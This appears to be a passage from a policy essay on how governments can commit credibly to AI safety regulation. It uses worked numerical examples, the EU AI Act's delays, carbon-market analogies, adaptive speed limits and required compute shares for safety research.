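Legislators can instead protect firms that met an earlier standard. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), some providers of systems that generate content had until 2 December 2026 to meet one of the Act's transparency duties, if their systems were on the market before 2 August. Longer protection would give firms more reason to invest early, but it would also keep a bad standard in use for longer. Suppose longer protection reduced the loss from firms' doubt from 0.4D to 0.2D but raised the expected loss from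 a wrong rule from 6 to 10. It would then improve the revisable rule if D were above 20, and the revisable rule would beat a firm commitment until D reached 50 instead of 35.

Protection that depends on a release date also lets a developer qualify by rushing out a model before it is ready. Protecting developers who completed a required test by a certain date would reward safety work instead.

Review dates tell firms how long they can rely on the current rule. The Federal Reserve did something similar when it left its stress-test capital requirements unchanged until 2027. But firms may stop investing as the date approaches, as they do in Stokey's model of a tax change. Suppose a testing programme takes 13 months to build and another two years to pay for itself. If the government reviews the rule every three years, even a developer that starts the day after a review will not recover its money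 until a month after the next one. A law could reduce this problem by requiring two years' notice before any change takes effect, but the government would then take longer to correct a serious mistake.

### Choosing who can change the rule

Firms may trust a rule more if elected politicians cannot easily change it. Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski (2012), in *Credible commitment in carbon policy*, trace doubt about carbon policy to three sources: strategic behaviour by governments and firms, new knowledge about climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions, and political change. They consider long-term legislation, an independent carbon agency, and securitization, which gives investors legal claims tied to the policy. They also point out that a drawback of commitment is lost flexibility.

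An independent agency is best suited to reducing uncertainty caused by political change, because its officials can keep the same policy after an election. It cannot remove uncertainty caused by new knowledge, since a good agency would change a rule when the evidence changed. An AI developer would therefore have less reason to fear a sudden repeal but would still have to guess what the agency would learn about AI.

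The European Union considered this approach after the price of its carbon permits crashed. *After Monetary Policy, Climate Policy* (Grosjean, Acworth et al., 2014) analysed the debate over handing the permit market to an independent authority. The foundation Stiftung Mercator reported that a "carbon central bank" with real discretion would need both an EU treaty change and democratic support.

The EU instead chose a formula, under which a reserve takes permits out of future auctions when too many are in circulation. Firms can therefore predict how supply will respond to a surplus. But before the reserve began operating in 2019, legislators doubled the rate at which it absorbs permits. They could do this because a formula written into ordinary law is no harder to change than the rest of the law.

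Governments can also fix a safety target and leave the methods to private regulators. California's certification scheme under SB 813 is similar in some ways. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a version of this approach in which AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator, and the regulators compete to find better ways of checking that companies meet the government's targets. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, and companies see its decision before choosing how careful to be.

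Paying these regulators for every unsafe company they catch can lead them to choose poor tests. Suppose a regulator loses 1 per company before any government payment if it uses good tests, and breaks even if it uses poor ones. The government pays a bounty of 3 for each unsafe company caught. If good tests persuade every company to be careful, the regulator catches nobody, collects no bounty and loses 1 per company, so it will choose poor tests.

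Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found. If the payment is 3, a regulator that uses good tests earns 2, while one that uses poor tests risks losing the payment. This works only if the government can discover what regulators have missed, so the government still needs its own experts. If the risk from AI turns out to be low, the scheme may also slow companies down for little benefit.

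### A timetable without a standard

The EU's AI Act fixed the dates of its high-risk rules but left many technical details open. A firm that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties, but the standards were not ready when legislators passed the Act. According to European Parliament Research, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025.

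In 2026 the EU adopted the Commission's proposed delay, partly because the standards were late. Most high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply. The standards bodies published a standard on quality management in October 2026, but the others were still unfinished.

A fixed date can encourage firms to start slow work, such as recruiting testers. It is less useful for work that depends on the missing standard, and firms have less reason to rely on it once a government has moved it. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) cites studies and surveys that link legal uncertainty about AI to hesitant investment and uneven preparation, though such surveys have the same weaknesses as the executive polls on AI.

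The Commission first proposed that the duties for most high-risk systems start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027. This would have guaranteed firms some time to prepare, but they would not have known when it would begin. Legislators chose fixed dates instead.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that the EU had only given itself more time. Raposo considers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems excessive, so would have preferred to see them reduced rather than delayed. But the criticism also applies if the requirements are right, because a government that delays a rule without using the time to improve it or finish its standards incurs the loss D and gains little.

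Regulators could use the delay to learn through sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision. Each EU member state should have at least one running by 2 August 2027. That is four months before most of the high-risk rules apply, so lessons from sandboxes that open close to that date will probably come too late to affect how firms first prepare for the rules.

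### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A government that can revise a rule may be tempted to revise it for the wrong reasons. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may be beneficial or dangerous, and cannot scale it back down. Both the firm and the regulator learn about the technology as its use grows and as time passes. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it takes too much risk because it bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain.

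Their solution is an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator sets a cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. It then adjusts the path of future caps as it learns. The firm pays no tax or penalty below the cap and may not exceed it.

Suppose each unit of use brings a benefit of 1 a year if an AI system is safe and causes harm of 3 a year if it is dangerous. Full use is 100 units, and the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance the system is dangerous. Using at least 10 units for a year will show whether the system is dangerous, but nobody can withdraw the units already in use.

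| Use in the first year | Expected net benefit, first year | Expected net benefit, second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 units | 2 | 74 | 76 |
| 100 units | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The regulator should cap use at 10 units, then raise the cap to 100 if the system proves safe. A firm that received all the benefit but bore only a third of the harm would expect to gain 120 from full use and 84 from the trial, so without a cap it would choose full use immediately.

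If the same firm had private evidence that the system was 90% likely to be dangerous, it would release nothing, even though the cap allowed 10 units. The regulator does not need to know about this evidence, because when even a firm that takes too much risk chooses to go slower, going slower is also good for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, for this reason, no other rule guarantees society a better result across everything the firm might know or want.

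They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with this guarantee. If a rule rewarded the firm for scaling up further below the cap, for instance, the regulator would later do better by removing the reward, whereas the speed limit has no such reward. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, also supports a cap that tightens or loosens as the regulator learns, but in a model where learning comes only from scaling up.

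The speed limit solves the problem of a regulator that is tempted to break its word. But a developer still does not know where next year's cap will be, so it may delay work whose value depends on the cap. The model cannot predict the size of this delay because it leaves out the firm's spending on safety. In an extension, a dangerous technology can become safe over time, but the chance of this depends on how slowly the firm scales up, not on how much it spends on safety.

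The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out foreign competitors that could ignore the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it, and they think AI may still be some distance from needing one.

### Committing to a share of computing power

A government may be able to commit early, even if it knows little about safety research, by promising a level of effort instead of a result. Gan (2026) examines this possibility in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Like Gan's model of risk ceilings, discussed in the case for early commitment, the paper assumes that development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. In the model, the developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research.

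A regulator can increase the safety share, but it has promised that customers will lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. The first paper's 12-month limit on delays still applies. In the main version of the model, if the regulator knows how productive safety research is, the best constant safety share is about 15%. The extra computing power comes from customers, and the risk falls to about 58%.

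Gan then has the regulator choose constant shares without knowing which of 13 descriptions of safety research is correct. The descriptions differ, for example, in how productive the research is and how well its results carry over to stronger models. In ten of them, the resulting risk is within 0.15 percentage points of what the regulator could have achieved by choosing from the same rules with full knowledge. Across all the limits on lost services that Gan tested, the gap is at most 0.28 points.

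Not knowing how well safety research works does little harm because it hardly changes the regulator's best choice. The loss to customers and the delay to new models depend on how the developer divides its computing power, not on how well safety research works. The regulator therefore knows in advance which divisions keep the loss and delay acceptable, and roughly the same divisions reduce risk most in all ten cases. In the three-way comparison, this resembles having a high chance of being slightly wrong with almost no harm, which favours a firm commitment.

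In the other three cases, safety research also makes models more capable. A larger safety share then delays progress less than the regulator expected, and the regulator would have required more safety work had it known. Not knowing this adds as much as 5.9 percentage points of risk in the main version. A regulator with time to learn one fact before committing would therefore do better to find out whether safety research speeds up capabilities than whether it is unusually unproductive.

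Gan's earlier risk ceiling was harder to promise, because a developer could stay below it only if safety research was productive enough. A required share is easier to keep but guarantees much less. In the main version, the chosen rule leaves a 99% risk of catastrophe if the danger continues after development ends. The comparison also covers only constant shares and relies on an assumed scenario rather than measurements of safety research.

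A regulator that knows how safety research works can reduce risk more by changing the required safety share over time than by keeping it constant, for the same sacrifice by customers. Requiring a share of about 26% at first and returning it to 5% once capabilities are 30% of the way to their final level lowers the risk to about 52%. Early research protects against more of the later danger, and it takes computing power from customers while models are least useful. A law that increased safety research only after models became dangerous would lose much of this advantage.

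Enforcement would depend on distinguishing safety research from capability research, and developers do not yet keep the records needed to do this. Gan reports that Anthropic estimated it used about 6% of its research computing power for safety, based on best-effort labels covering a single week. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for independent auditors to assess their controls but sets no amount of computing power for safety. Without a clear definition of safety research, a developer could meet part of a 15% requirement by relabelling existing work.
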